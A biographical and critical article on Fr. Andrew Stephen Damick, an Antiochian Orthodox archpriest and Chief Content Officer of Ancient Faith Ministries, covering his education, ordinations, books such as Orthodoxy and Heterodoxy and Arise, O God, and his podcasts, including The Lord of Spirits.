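# Fr. Andrew Stephen Damick: Antiochian Orthodox priest, author and podcaster

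## Education, ordination and church posts

Andrew Stephen Damick is an American writer, podcaster and archpriest in the Antiochian Orthodox Christian Archdiocese of North America. Since August 2020 he has been Chief Content Officer of Ancient Faith Ministries, the archdiocese's media department. Before that he spent thirteen years in parish work, eleven of them as pastor of St. Paul Antiochian Orthodox Church in Emmaus, Pennsylvania. He grew up Evangelical and became Orthodox as a university student in North Carolina. He moved back there in 2026.

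### The Antiochian Archdiocese and its clergy

Orthodox Christians in North America share one faith but belong to several overlapping church bodies, each with its own bishops. The Antiochian Archdiocese is the North American branch of the Patriarchate of Antioch, an ancient Middle Eastern church. The archdiocese goes back to the Syro-Arabian Mission of St. Raphael of Brooklyn, and it celebrated the mission's 125th anniversary at its Brooklyn cathedral in October 2019, according to St Vladimir's Seminary's *Fr. Adrian Budica elevated to archpriest* (2019). The Orthodox Church in America is a separate body, but Antiochian students often attend its seminaries, as Damick did.

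Metropolitan Archbishop Saba currently leads the archdiocese, and other senior clergy oversee its dioceses for him. The Antiochian Orthodox Christian Archdiocese of North America's *Diocesan Oversight Assignments* (2024) lists their duties, which include dealing with parish problems that could not be solved locally and recommending candidates for seminary and ordination. The hierarchy assigns priests to parishes and can reassign them.

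A man enters the major orders of clergy as a deacon, who assists at services but cannot celebrate the Eucharist. If a bishop later ordains him priest, he can celebrate it, baptize and hear confessions. Married men can become deacons and priests, but they must marry before ordination. Archpriest (protopresbyter, from Greek) is an honour for a married priest and brings no further sacramental powers.

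On the day he became an archpriest, Damick told his guests that, by custom in the archdiocese, a parish writes to the bishop asking him to elevate its pastor, and the bishop gives the priest a cross to wear (Damick, 2016, *This Good News is Who I Am*). He recalled Metropolitan Philip saying at his seminary commencement that a priest's "real graduation" was a grateful letter from parishioners after ten years. Damick was elevated within a month of his tenth anniversary as a priest, but Bishop Thomas, who elevated him, has said that ten years in the priesthood is not the ground for the honour. Speaking at another priest's elevation, the bishop said that he grants it for the ability to lead and to be an example to other priests (St Vladimir's Seminary, 2021, *Fr Christopher Eid elevated to archpriest*).

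### Ancient Faith Ministries

Damick's present employer grew out of a publisher and a radio station, both with Evangelical roots. The New Covenant Apostolic Order, a group of Evangelicals moving toward an older, liturgical kind of Christianity, set up Conciliar Press as its publisher in 1977. The group later took the name Evangelical Orthodox Church. The Antiochian Archdiocese received the group, along with its press, in 1987.

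John Maddex, who had managed the Moody Institute's 35 radio stations, launched Ancient Faith Radio in 2004 as an internet stream of Orthodox church music and added podcasts the next year. In 2008 the station and the press merged to form Conciliar Media Ministries, an official department of the archdiocese. More people knew the station's name than the publisher's, so in 2013 the organisation became Ancient Faith Ministries and the press became Ancient Faith Publishing. The organisation added a blog platform in 2014, film production in 2015 and an e-book shop in 2016.

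One archdiocese owns the ministry, but it serves all of them and has contributors and listeners from across the Orthodox jurisdictions. In a 2011 survey of the radio audience, converts outnumbered people raised Orthodox by nearly three to one, so a content chief who had converted after growing up in an Evangelical missionary family would have a good deal in common with his audience.

### From the theatre to the parish

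The fullest account of Damick's career is *About Fr. Andrew*, a biography on his Ancient Faith Ministries blog. His parents left US Navy life for Evangelical missionary work in 1983, and the family lived on Guam from 1985 to 1990. From 1994 to 2001 he studied at North Carolina State University in Raleigh, where he earned a Bachelor of Arts in English Language and Literature with minors in Religion, Classical Studies and Ancient Greek. He worked as a stagehand throughout his studies and became a supervisor and trainer at the university's Stewart Theatre. After graduating he continued in stage work, partly as a lighting designer, until he left for seminary. In 2020 he described his decade in live production as part of the experience he was bringing to his media job.

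In the 2016 speech, Damick dated his decision to become Orthodox to 2 October 1997, based on an old email he had found, which he had begun while still undecided and finished with his mind made up. Two days later he wrote to the local Orthodox priest, whom he had met once, to ask what he had to do. The parish was All Saints Antiochian Orthodox Church in Raleigh. According to the parish's own history, its founders came from most of the Orthodox jurisdictions in the country, started in 1991 and worshipped in English. Damick joined the church there at Pascha, the Orthodox Easter, in 1998.

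In September 2004 he entered St. Tikhon's Orthodox Theological Seminary in South Canaan, Pennsylvania. He graduated in May 2007 with a Master of Divinity, *summa cum laude* and with honours in Church History. His thesis was on the founding of the Antiochian Archdiocese. While he was a student, Bishop Thomas ordained him deacon on 30 October 2005 at St. George Church in Allentown, Pennsylvania, and Bishop Antoun of Miami ordained him priest on 29 October 2006, back at All Saints in Raleigh.

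His first post was as assistant pastor of St. George Cathedral in Charleston, West Virginia, where he served under the dean, Olof Scott, from June 2007 to June 2009. In July 2009 the archdiocese gave him his own parish, St. Paul in Emmaus. He had started by 5 July, the date of a sermon from Emmaus on his blog (Damick 2009). In another post that month, he calls himself pastor and explains how the property next to the church was connected to the town's founding.

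He stayed for eleven years. Bishop Thomas made him an archpriest at St. Paul's on 2 October 2016, and Damick told the congregation that day, "I'm not going anywhere." In his last sermon as pastor, he said the parish was larger than when he received it, and "deeper and better developed". This was his own assessment, and he gave no membership figures.

Damick also held roles outside his parish. He joined his diocese's communications staff in 2007, served for some years on the archdiocese's department for liturgics and translations, and presided over the Lehigh Valley Orthodox Clergy Brotherhood, an association of local priests, from 2013 to 2022. He was a founding administrator of OrthodoxWiki, an online encyclopedia.

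In June 2025, long after leaving the pastorate, he earned his third degree, a Master of Arts in Language and Literature with honours from Signum University, an online institution. His thesis was on the gods in J. R. R. Tolkien's fiction.

### Chief Content Officer

Damick announced his career change on his blog on 4 June 2020. In Ancient Faith Ministries' *Announcement* (2020), he wrote that he would join the staff on 1 August in a new full-time post, after almost eleven years of contributing podcasts, books and blog posts in his spare time. Most of the job would be the work he already did, but done properly. For example, he hoped to travel to make audio documentaries, which a full-time pastor could not make regularly.

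He was also to recruit and mentor contributors, and to help decide which books the ministry published and which bloggers and podcasters it took on. He had to see that its productions stayed faithful to Orthodox Christianity without sliding into "harmful polemic". In a more recent short biography, Damick says of the job, "Mostly that means I make content such as books and podcasts", then adds that he helps to recruit and mentor contributors, sets and enforces content policy, and advises the ministry's leaders. "Enforce" is a stronger word than he used in 2020, but he may just be describing the same authority more briefly, or his authority may have grown.

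Damick explained that the ministry wanted such a person because it had grown larger and more complex, and an idea from a few years back had become a real need. Weeks earlier, the ministry had appealed for emergency funds as the pandemic hit its finances, and he added a postscript for readers who wondered whether it could afford him. He wrote that the decision predated the effects of the virus, that the process of assigning his successor was already under way, and that the Church ought to expand its work in a crisis. He said that, as far as he knew, no one in the English-speaking Orthodox world had held a position like it.

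He wrote in June that the ministry was hiring him; according to his later biographies, the metropolitan assigned him. The two accounts are consistent because the ministry is a department of the archdiocese, and a priest needs his hierarch's assignment to work for it.

The same assignment gave him "attached" status at St. Paul's. An attached priest belongs to a parish and can take part in its services, but another priest runs it, in this case Damick's friend Fr. Joseph. When Damick published his farewell sermon of 26 July 2020, a few readers on social media concluded that he was leaving the priesthood. He added a note to Ancient Faith Ministries' *My Last Word as a Pastor* (2020), explaining that "not all priests are pastors" and that he would continue in priestly ministry without being in charge of a parish. He had also told the congregation in the sermon that they might well hear him preach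 again, as one priest among others.

In 2026 Damick moved to North Carolina and changed parishes but kept his job at Ancient Faith Ministries. The ministry's chief executive reported in a message (Ancient Faith Ministries, 2026) that he had packed up his Emmaus studio that week and would leave within days. She announced the move under the heading "A Second Location", so the ministry apparently saw it as an expansion of its own. He is now an attached priest at All Saints in Raleigh, the parish where he became Orthodox and where Bishop Antoun ordained him. The move also put him in a different diocese, Miami and the Southeast, which Bishop Nicholas oversees, according to the All Saints Antiochian Orthodox Church home page.

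Damick's title is still Chief Content Officer. It appears in the chief executive's message about the move, in the short biography in which he names Raleigh as his parish, and in *Fr. Andrew Stephen Damick*, an undated Ancient Faith Ministries profile for listeners.

### How reliable the record is

Nearly all of these dates come from Damick himself or his employer. That is normal for a living clergyman, and nothing in the record looks inflated, but some facts are much better supported than others.

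The evidence for Damick's employment is the strongest. Ancient Faith Ministries is the authority on who its Chief Content Officer is, and as a department of the archdiocese it is very unlikely to have called him an archpriest for years if he were not one. The pieces in religion columnist Terry Mattingly's *Father Andrew Damick* also quote him, first as a priest of St. Paul in Emmaus and then, during the pandemic, as the ministry's chief content officer. Mattingly is independent of Damick's employer but not of the church, since he is an Orthodox layman.

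A journalist's reporting and posts that Damick wrote at the time therefore support the Emmaus pastorate. The announcement and farewell sermon that he published in the summer of 2020 document its end. In Raleigh, All Saints Antiochian Orthodox Church (2026) has posted sermons that he preached on 4 October and 1 November, which confirm that he preaches there. The source for his formal status as an attached priest is still his own biography.

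The evidence for his degrees is patchier. Signum's event page, *Tolkien's Gods* (Damick, 2025), records that he presented his master's thesis on 30 May 2025. The university's podcast notes for the same talk, *Divine Council Theology in J.R.R. Tolkien's Middle-earth* (Damick, 2025), explain that master's students write the thesis at the end of their programme. This fits well with a June graduation, but neither page records the award. Both pages also list his earlier degrees from North Carolina State and St. Tikhon's, in a speaker's note that he presumably supplied himself. Graduate schools normally check an applicant's first degree, which gives the BA a little indirect support.

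In a column on the death of Fr. Matthew Baker, a St. Tikhon's graduate, Mattingly mentions that the Damicks and the Bakers had shared a backyard in seminary. This supports Damick's account of his time at seminary, but he is the only source for the dates and honours.

The ordinations have the weakest support of all. An older biography, Roads from Emmaus' *Fr. Andrew Stephen Damick*, gives the same days, bishops and churches as the current one, but the two don't count as separate sources. They share whole sentences, and the newer is plainly a revision of the older, so an error in the older would have passed into the newer. The details could be checked against the archdiocese's printed notices of ordinations and assignments for October 2005 and October 2006.

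The older biography also still lists Damick as pastor of St. Paul's, which was true when he wrote it. It includes his 2013 election to head the clergy brotherhood but not his 2014 book, so he probably last revised it around 2013, and it is reliable enough for the years before that. The long biography on his current blog is also becoming outdated. It covers events up to his Signum degree in June 2025 but still lists his home as Emmaus, so the short biography is more reliable for anything after the move.

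## Books and other writings

Damick has written or co-written six books, all for Ancient Faith Publishing, which was called Conciliar Press when the first came out. *Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy*, his first book, surveys other religions from an Orthodox standpoint. The later books are mostly about Orthodox Christianity itself, and since 2021 he has written a good deal about angels and demons.

The evidence about the books' contents is uneven. The sources for *Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy* are Damick's own posts, excerpts and reviews, and those for *Arise, O God* are reviews and an interview. For *An Introduction to God* and *Bearing God*, the sources are short extracts and publisher's descriptions. The only source for *The Lord of Spirits* is a publisher's description, and the evidence for *The Wolf and the Cross* is little more than a title and a date.

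### Early reference work and history

Damick's early writing was mostly reference work and church history. He wrote or made major contributions to more than 250 articles on OrthodoxWiki, according to his Ancient Faith Ministries biography, and three for the *Encyclopedia of Christianity in the United States*. He also co-founded Orthodox History, the website of the Society for Orthodox Christian History in the Americas. The Bible software company Logos, in its author's note for *An Introduction to God*, lists him as a founding member and an associate director of the society.

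His 2007 seminary thesis, "The Archbishop's Wife", covers Archbishop Aftimios Ofiesh of Brooklyn, the American Orthodox Catholic Church and the beginnings of Damick's archdiocese, between 1880 and 1934. Ofiesh tried to set up a single American church for Orthodox Christians of every background. In 1933 he married, which Orthodox bishops may not do.

### Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy

Damick's first book began as lectures at the Charleston cathedral in November 2008. In Ancient Faith's *Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy turns one!* (2012), he recalled thinking of them as an "exercise in encyclopedia-making". He wanted to catalogue nearly every religious movement in the world, especially the Christian ones, and summarise how each agreed with and differed from the Orthodox Church. He expected hardly anyone to come, but he told Mathis (2012), in *Interview with Fr. Andrew Stephen Damick, Author of Orthodoxy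 and Heterodoxy*, that he never had fewer than fifty listeners and sometimes had a hundred.

He gave the lectures again in Emmaus in 2009, this time recording them as a podcast, and the following February the press asked him for a book. He turned about 60,000 words of lectures into 72,000 words of text, correcting errors and softening claims he had stated too absolutely. The book went on sale in May 2011.

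In Ancient Faith's *Doctrine matters* (2012), the opening post of a group blog named after the book, he explained why he thought such comparisons were worth making. He wrote that most Christians no longer care about doctrine, and he blamed pietism, a Protestant movement that in his view has taught people in every church to value sincere feeling and good behaviour over correct belief. He argued that belief nonetheless shapes behaviour. Someone who believes "once saved, always saved", for example, can logically spend a lifetime in sin and feel safe. He compared doctrine to a how-to manual for union with God and said that people who follow a different manual get different results.

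Damick therefore sets out the Orthodox position first and compares other beliefs with it. *What's in the Revised Orthodoxy & Heterodoxy?* (Damick, 2016) gives a draft contents list that follows this plan. The opening chapter covers the Trinity, Christ, salvation and the Church, and about two dozen historical heresies. The book then works outward from Roman Catholicism to the Lutheran, Reformed and Anglican churches, then to Anabaptists, Quakers and Baptists, and then to Evangelicals. Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses and similar groups follow, and non-Christian religions come last.

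He also describes modern groups in terms of the old heresies. For instance, he discusses Evangelical individualism and escapism under the heading "The New Gnostics?" But he ends each of the two chapters on the Reformation with a section on common ground, and he does not claim to know exactly who is outside the Church. In an extract from the first edition in Logos' *Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy*, he writes that the Orthodox know where the Church is but do not judge where it is not.

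### One comparison in two versions

Damick printed the old and new texts of his treatment of the Immaculate Conception together in *Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy 2.0 is now here. Here's an excerpt* (Ancient Faith, 2015), which makes it a good example of his method. This Catholic doctrine concerns Mary's conception, not Jesus's. Pope Pius IX declared in 1854 that God had preserved her from original sin from the first moment of her existence.

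The original version is a single paragraph. Damick argues that the doctrine, taken with the Catholic view of original sin, puts Christ outside human nature and makes him "not truly human". He also argues that it makes Mary's holiness no great achievement, since she could not have sinned. He writes that the clearest argument against it is Mary's death, because a person born without original sin could not have died.

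In the revised version he quotes the papal definition and the Catholic Catechism before criticising them. According to the Catechism, Mary needed this grace in order to agree freely to become Christ's mother. Damick now objects that this reason implies too dark a view of the fall, because the Orthodox believe that everyone, Mary included, can still choose God, even with an impaired freedom. He writes that the Orthodox instead believe the Holy Spirit purified Mary at the Annunciation, when the angel told her she would bear Christ, and only after she had agreed. He cites a hymn for the feast and the theologian St. John of Damascus in support.

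Damick no longer charges that the doctrine makes Christ "not truly human". That charge would be hard to reconcile with what he now writes, that Christ took on human nature as it was before the fall and suffered hunger and fatigue by choice. He keeps the argument from Mary's death but rewords it to say that she could not have died if she had been born without "the effects of original sin". A Catholic could still reply that the 1854 definition covers the stain of original sin and does not mention mortality.

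Damick adds a new objection, asking why God needed to become man if he could restore Mary by a special grace, and why he did not save everyone that way. This objection is weaker, because the definition Damick quotes makes Mary's grace depend on the merits of Christ.

Readers disagreed in the comments about whether he had described Orthodox teaching correctly. One was "somewhat shocked" by the statement that Christ's human nature was unfallen, having concluded that Christ had to take on fallen humanity to heal it. Another praised the same passage as the teaching of the Church Fathers. A third pointed out that an Orthodox priest, Panteleimon Manoussakis, accepts the Immaculate Conception. Damick replied that this was very much a minority view and that he could cover such issues only in summary.

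### The second edition

The revised edition came out in 2017 and is almost twice as long, at about 136,000 words. Damick wrote a new chapter on Pentecostalism that covers the Azusa Street revival, faith healing and the prosperity gospel. He also added material on newer Evangelical movements and many smaller religions, including Santeria, Rastafarianism and the cargo cults. The edition also includes a short history of Christianity, an epilogue on relations with the non-Orthodox, and an appendix on his own conversion.

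Damick wrote the first edition mainly for Orthodox Christians, and almost everyone who contacted him about it was Orthodox or thinking of becoming so. He wrote the second edition for other readers as well and adjusted the tone to suit them. The subtitle changed from *Exploring Belief Systems Through the Lens of the Ancient Christian Faith* to *Finding the Way to Christ in a Complicated Religious Landscape*. Several non-Orthodox reviewers checked his drafts, including, for the Catholic chapter, a Benedictine monk who had left Orthodoxy for Catholicism. Damick's publisher calls the book a bestseller but gives no figures.

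### Charges of unfairness

The motto of Damick's blog is "Neither polemic nor compromise, but engagement". Some readers of the first edition thought he had fallen short of it.

Before the book was published, a few Catholics came to the Emmaus lectures and criticised them. Damick told Mathis that some of them did not know their own church's teaching, but that others had caught real mistakes, which he corrected for print. In 2015 a Catholic reader named Tom, who was drawn to Orthodoxy and liked much of the book, wrote that it still wrongly described original sin as personal guilt for Adam's act, which the Catechism denies.

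Tom also objected to Damick's mockery of indulgences "of 300 days". He explained that the figure meant the equivalent of 300 days of penance in the ancient Church, and never 300 fewer days in purgatory. Damick answered that both points were part of the revision. A blogger who favours Catholic–Orthodox dialogue was harsher in *Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy* (2012), accusing Damick of building "a tower of cards" to blow it down, but gave no examples.

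The most detailed review from outside Orthodoxy is by Nick Peters, a Protestant apologist, on the blog Deeper Waters. Peters thought Damick tried to be fair, and agreed with him that many Protestant churches are anti-intellectual. His main complaint was about *sola scriptura*, the Reformation principle of "Scripture alone". Peters takes it to mean that Scripture is the only infallible authority, which still allows tradition a lesser authority. He wrote that Damick never properly defines the principle and treats it as a rejection of tradition. At one point Damick argues only that *if* it means rejecting all tradition, a church has no way to correct its theology. Peters replied that Damick should have found out whether it does mean that, and that if it doesn't, the argument is a straw man.

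That criticism is fair, because the book is meant to describe what other people believe. The 2016 contents list keeps the section on *sola scriptura* but does not show whether Damick added a definition. Peters also complained that Protestantism gets more than 100 pages, while all the non-Christian religions together get about 20. This complaint matters less, because Damick had offered the lectures as a guide to the religions of his listeners' neighbours and friends.

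Orthodox opinion of the first edition was mixed. Damick (2011), in *Review of Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy from Leitourgeia kai Qurbana*, pointed his readers to a favourable review by Richard Barrett, then a doctoral student in history. But an Orthodox reviewer, writing in *Orthodoxy & Heterodoxy* (2017) on the blog Conversi ad Dominum, had found the first edition's account of Lutheranism "too simplistic and flat" and its account of Catholicism full of tired caricatures. Damick had evidently taken much of the criticism seriously, and the same reviewer thought the second edition far better and planned to use it for teaching in the parish.

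### An Introduction to God and Bearing God

While writing *An Introduction to God* (2014), Damick told Mathis it was for "the unchurched and the ex-churched", people who had never had a religion or had given one up, probably in disgust or hopelessness. He called it a tough assignment and said he was not always sure he knew the answers.

The book has 192 pages and five chapters. The first chapter covers where God is, and the others cover who God is, why to go to church, whom to trust, and why to be moral. In the extracts on the Logos page, Damick asks readers to set aside their preconceptions and begin with wonder. He also explains that Christians meet God as distinct persons, through Jesus Christ, and do not hope to be absorbed into God.

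If only the apostles' tradition guarantees a correct reading of the Bible, Peters had asked, how does Damick know that his church has that tradition, when Catholics and Mormons make similar claims for their own authorities? Better descriptions of other churches could not answer this question. Damick comes closest to answering it in the prologue to *Bearing God* (2017), which he posted in Ancient Faith's *Sneak Preview of My New Book* (2016).

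The book is about St. Ignatius of Antioch, an early bishop and martyr whose letters Damick read in 1997, the year he decided to become Orthodox. Damick took Ignatius to be a direct disciple of the apostles, and when the letters contradicted his own Evangelicalism on many points, he concluded that Ignatius was right and he was wrong. The letters also matched what he had been reading about the Orthodox Church. This argument has some force against Evangelicalism, but Catholics honour Ignatius too, and the letters alone are unlikely to settle the matter between Catholics and the Orthodox.

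According to the publisher's description from Holy Cross, *Bearing God* tells the life of St. Ignatius and then discusses five themes from his letters: martyrdom, salvation in Christ, the bishop, the unity of the Church and the Eucharist. Damick says in the prologue that he is not a specialist in Ignatius or the Church Fathers, and that he reads the letters as a pastor, partly for practical advice.

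### Arise, O God and the divine council

*Arise, O God: The Gospel of Christ's Defeat of Demons, Sin, and Death* (2021) is a pocket-sized book of 152 pages. Damick wrote it to counter what he calls "the sales pitch". *The Gospel of victory* (Boivin, 2022) explains this as the habit of presenting the gospel as the solution to each person's private problem of how to be saved. Damick thinks personal salvation is only part of the message.

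Damick laid out his argument in *The Gospel, reenchanted* (2022), an interview with the Catholic broadcaster Salt + Light Media. He said that in the first century the Greek word *evangelion*, usually translated as "good news", meant the announcement of a military victory. A herald rode into town and proclaimed who the victor was, what he had won, and what he expected of the people he was about to rule. The book follows the same plan, with chapters on who Christ is, what he accomplished, and what he asks of his followers.

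If the gospel announces a victory, there must be a defeated enemy. Modern Christians would name sin or death. Damick agrees with both, but says the first hearers would have thought of demons. He relies on the divine council, the biblical picture of God presiding over an assembly of angelic beings. The book's title comes from Psalm 82, in which God stands among the "gods" and judges them. Damick reads titles such as "God of gods" and "Most High God" in the same way, arguing that these comparisons make no sense unless there are lesser spiritual beings.

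In Damick's account, Christ made the world and assigned angelic powers to govern it for him. Some fell by accepting human worship, which began paganism and enslaved the worshippers. Christ came to take back what was his, so his victory is a fact whether or not anyone responds to it, and each person has to choose a side. People then keep the commandments out of loyalty to Christ rather than fear of punishment.

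Damick gave no ancient examples of these announcements in the interview, so his account of the word there rests on his own authority. He also overstated how bad the pagan world was when he said that the vast majority of people in the Roman Empire were not legally persons. That was roughly true of slaves, but most people in the empire were free, even if they were not citizens.

The interviewer, Benjamin Boivin, asked whether the book offered a "re-enchanted" gospel. Damick hoped so, although he had not written it to join that discussion. By re-enchantment he means engaging with the whole world, seen and unseen, and he thinks that perception follows right practice. He said, for example, that the yearly house blessing purifies a home and that the incense in church affects the people there whether or not they understand it.

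He still compared churches as he had in his first book. He said that the Orthodox had kept this way of living more fully than anyone else, while Catholics had laid much of it aside. He said that many Protestants had gone from bare walls to lights and fog machines and that, as a former stagehand, he had noticed that the professional productions he worked on were much better than those in church.

Catholic reviewers liked *Arise, O God* much more than some Catholic readers had liked his first book. Boivin called it "a pocket masterpiece". In *Creativity and Obedience*, published in Dappled Things, the Catholic journalist John Tuttle discussed a less prominent theme, in which Damick presents God as an artist and Adam's naming of the animals as a share in God's creative work. Near the end, Damick describes repentance as becoming God's finished work. The warmer reception is not surprising, since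 the book's main argument contains little that a Catholic would have to reject.

### The latest books and the Tolkien thesis

When *Arise, O God* appeared, the website The Symbolic World, which interviewed Damick about it, noted that the book captured much of what he had been discussing on his podcast with Fr. Stephen De Young. *The Lord of Spirits* (2023), at 264 pages, is a fuller treatment. The publisher's description, as given by Holy Cross, calls it "a distillation and expansion" of the podcast of the same name. It is for readers who are tired of secular materialism and want to know what the spiritual world is like and how to engage with it well.

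Damick then wrote about the divine council in literature in his 2025 thesis for Signum University, "Tolkien's Gods: Divine Council Theology in J. R. R. Tolkien's Middle-earth Legendarium". Tolkien's mythology parallels the divine council in that a single creator has angelic powers, the Valar, who govern the world under him, and the mightiest of the angelic beings rebels.

*The Wolf and the Cross* (2025) is both a book and a film. Damick made the film, a pilgrimage documentary, with Richard Rohlin, who co-hosts two of his podcasts. Damick's biography on the Ancient Faith Ministries blog lists the book among those he wrote or co-wrote, but does not describe its contents. According to the biography, his work has been translated into seven languages, including Mandarin, Romanian, Lithuanian and Vietnamese. The Mandarin translation of *Arise, O God* is free to download from his blog.

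## Podcasts and their reception

Damick has been broadcasting since 2007, the year he began parish work. His early podcasts were mostly recordings of his preaching and teaching. He later added interviews, and then long conversations with a regular co-host. The best known of these is *The Lord of Spirits*, a live call-in show about angels, demons and saints that he has hosted with Fr. Stephen De Young since September 2020.

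### Sermons, comparisons and interviews

The *Roads from Emmaus* podcast carries Damick's sermons and talks. On the blog of the same name (2014), he wrote that Christians hope for "life after life after death", meaning the resurrection of the body, and so can grieve without despair. This is ordinary pastoral teaching, unlike the discussions of giants and fallen angels in his later shows. The *Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy* podcast began with the Emmaus lectures on other beliefs.

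Damick interviews guests on *Orthodox Engagement*. He has talked with the historian Matthew Namee about the shortage of Orthodox clergy in the United States, and with a priest who had met five canonized saints. For an episode on St. Sophrony of Essex, he went to the English monastery the saint founded and recorded two of its nuns in the saint's study. When he left parish work, he hoped to do this kind of travelling.

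Damick hosted *The Areopagus* with Michael Landsman. The podcast is named after the hill in Athens associated with St. Paul's speech to the pagans about an unknown god. Damick's next two conversational podcasts, *Amon Sûl* and *The Great Tales*, were with Richard Rohlin, his partner on *The Wolf and the Cross*.

### Tolkien on *Amon Sûl*

Damick's podcast *Amon Sûl* takes its title from the Elvish name for Weathertop, a ruined watchtower in *The Lord of the Rings*. In the first episode, *The Fellowship of the Steve (or, The Eagles Are Coming!)* (Damick, 2019), he and Steven Christoforou discussed how a journey through Tolkien's Middle-earth might help people make their way through the modern secular world.

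In *Amon Sûl*, Damick and Rohlin discuss Tolkien, a Catholic, from an Orthodox Christian perspective. They compare his invented world with Christian teaching and look at where the two match and where they don't. In an episode on wizards with the fantasy author Nicholas Kotar, they discussed, among other things, how Maiar differ from angels. Gandalf and the other wizards are Maiar, lesser angelic beings in Tolkien's mythology.

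In the hundredth episode, *There's (No) Religion in Middle-earth*, Damick and Rohlin (2024) argued that the religion "really is in there", including prayer, worship and the invocation of saints. They were answering an obvious objection to the project. Tolkien wrote in a 1953 letter that he had left out or cut practically everything like religion from *The Lord of the Rings*, because the religious element was absorbed into the story and its symbolism.

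That goes further than Tolkien did, since prayer and invocation are religious practices and not just symbols. But the book contains some likely examples. Faramir's men stand and face west in silence before they eat, and Frodo cries out the name of Elbereth when the Ringwraiths attack on Weathertop. She is one of the Valar, so calling on her is more like calling on an angel than on a saint who once lived on earth.

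Damick and Rohlin stopped hosting *Amon Sûl* in November 2024, after 111 episodes. Fr. Anthony Cook took over and began reading through *The Lord of the Rings* a chapter at a time. Damick returned as a guest a year later, when Cook reached the hobbits' arrival in the village of Bree.

### How *The Lord of Spirits* works

De Young is a biblical scholar and the pastor of an Antiochian parish in Lafayette, Louisiana. The Symbolic World's *The Son of Man* recommends two of his books, *The Religion of the Apostles* and *God Is a Man of War*, and his Bible-study podcast, *The Whole Counsel of God*.

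*Trailer* (Damick and De Young, 2020) announced the show on 9 September 2020, the day before its first broadcast. Damick asked whether Christians need to "put brackets around" God, miracles and the Incarnation, and otherwise live as though only the visible world existed. The show's title is a name for God in 1 Enoch, an ancient Jewish book. De Young said it parallels the Old Testament's "Lord of hosts", and Damick added that these hosts include the saints as well as the angels.

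The purpose is re-enchantment, which for Damick starts with practice. In his 2022 interview with Salt + Light Media, he recommended fasting in particular. He said that people can now have a meat sandwich delivered by pressing a few buttons, and that those who indulge their desires all week will find it hard to set them aside for two hours on Sunday.

The show airs live on the second and fourth Thursdays of the month. The hosts talk in the first part, take calls in the second, and continue into what they call the "third half". John Maddex, the founder of Ancient Faith Radio, later joked that Damick had pitched him a show "about giants and whatnot", in two parts that would secretly be three. Some episodes are prerecorded. The hosts recorded the one on giants in November 2020 and included messages that listeners had already sent.

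Episodes have become much longer. An early one ran for 105 minutes, while *Commander Shepherd* (Damick and De Young, 2026), about the early Christian text the Shepherd of Hermas, ran for 200. In an April 2026 episode on martyrdom, the calls did not start until 82 minutes in.

Counting the trailer, the show had released 138 episodes by 9 April 2026. The podcast directory Podfriend listed 141 as of 2 June. By 18 August the total was at least 144, including *Pantheon and Pandemonium XXI* (Damick and De Young, 2026), a session of recorded listener questions. Damick and De Young also have enough followers willing to travel to support a four-day conference, which was held in Pennsylvania in October 2025.

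None of this, including the 144 episodes the two priests made, shows how many people listen. An undated Apple Podcasts listing has 1,332 ratings, but many listeners never rate anything, and some who did may have stopped listening long ago.

### Who does what

De Young supplies most of the scholarship. During the second full episode, Damick thanked him for compiling most of their notes. A few months later, in *The Inevitability of Re-enchantment*, Damick (2021) told the icon carver and YouTuber Jonathan Pageau that he was "just beginning to understand this stuff myself". He said De Young explains it to him, and he then helps explain it to other people.

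On air, Damick introduces the topics, watches the time, and asks questions a listener might have. He also makes many of the comparisons to popular culture. When De Young described the angels present when Moses received the Law, Damick admitted that he had always pictured Charlton Heston alone on the mountain in *The Ten Commandments*.

On a live show, De Young said that *seraph*, the name of a high rank of angel, was an Egyptian word for a serpent. Damick suggested that *seraph* and *serpent* were related, but said he was guessing and would have to look it up. The words are not related. *Serpent* comes from a Latin verb for creeping, and *seraph* is a Hebrew word usually connected with burning, though the Bible also uses it for snakes.

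### An evening on the divine council

*Angels and Demons II* (De Young and Damick, 2020), which is about the divine council, is a good example of their method. Damick began with an icon, asking listeners to picture Christ on a throne among his angels and saints. Later he described the synthronon, the tiered seating behind the altar in some ancient churches, where the bishop sat with his priests around him. He was suggesting that Orthodox listeners had been seeing the divine council depicted for years.

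De Young then went through the biblical passages and chose 1 Kings 22 as the most difficult. In it, God wants King Ahab to go into a battle that will kill him, and asks the host of heaven who will entice him. A spirit volunteers to put lies in the mouths of Ahab's prophets, and God sends it. This looks very much like God using an evil spirit to trick someone.

De Young answered by reading further in the passage, where the prophet Micaiah tells Ahab all of this directly, warning him that the other prophets are lying and that he will die, so Ahab has to choose whom to believe. Damick followed with a passage from St. Gregory the Great, who took the host on God's left hand to be the fallen angels, serving God's judgment even as they pursue their own evil ends. Damick and De Young often move from a strange text to its wider story and then to a Church Father. Here the approach softens the problem,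 although God still sends the lying spirit.

After the previous episode, a few people on social media asked whether the hosts were polytheists. Damick replied that the Bible calls other spiritual beings "gods", but that sharing the word does not make them the same kind of being as God. De Young compared this with calling Christ a man without meaning that he is *just* a man.

Damick himself raised another objection, that Israel might simply have borrowed from pagans, since the Bible's cherubim resemble the winged guardians of Babylonian thrones and De Young had linked the seraphim to Egyptian cobras. De Young replied that anyone who makes this charge assumes the beings are not real. If they are real, he said, many ancient peoples would have encountered them and should have described them in similar ways.

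This defence is reasonable for someone who already believes in angels, but it gives a sceptic no reason to believe in them. Artistic images also spread through trade and conquest, so the resemblance would exist whether or not angels do.

De Young had less support for his claim that the idea of a war in heaven before the creation of the world came from John Milton and was not in the Fathers. St. Andrew of Caesarea supports him, writing that the Fathers placed the devil's fall after creation. But St. Gregory of Nazianzus held that God made the angels before everything else, and St. John of Damascus agreed with him, which allows for an earlier fall. The Old English poem *Genesis A*, which is centuries older than *Paradise Lost*, also has the rebel angels fall before God makes the world.

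Ashley, a former polytheist from Minnesota, phoned in to ask why a friend who worshipped Zeus had been told during his devotions to serve "the God we serve" instead. De Young thought that even demons can serve God despite themselves, and cited Paul's words to the Athenians that God was not far from them. Damick suggested that an unfallen angel might have reached the friend, but warned that demons lie and noted that neither host was a demonologist.

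A second caller, Martin from Pennsylvania, asked about paranormal experiences. Damick told him that all the Church's prayers help to drive off evil spirits. He described celebrating a liturgy after terrible news about someone he knew, and said it had felt like pushing against something until it gave way. De Young warned against Ouija boards and psychedelic drugs, which he thinks really do open people to spirits. He ended by recommending prayer, fasting and the services of the Church as the safe ways to seek the spiritual world.

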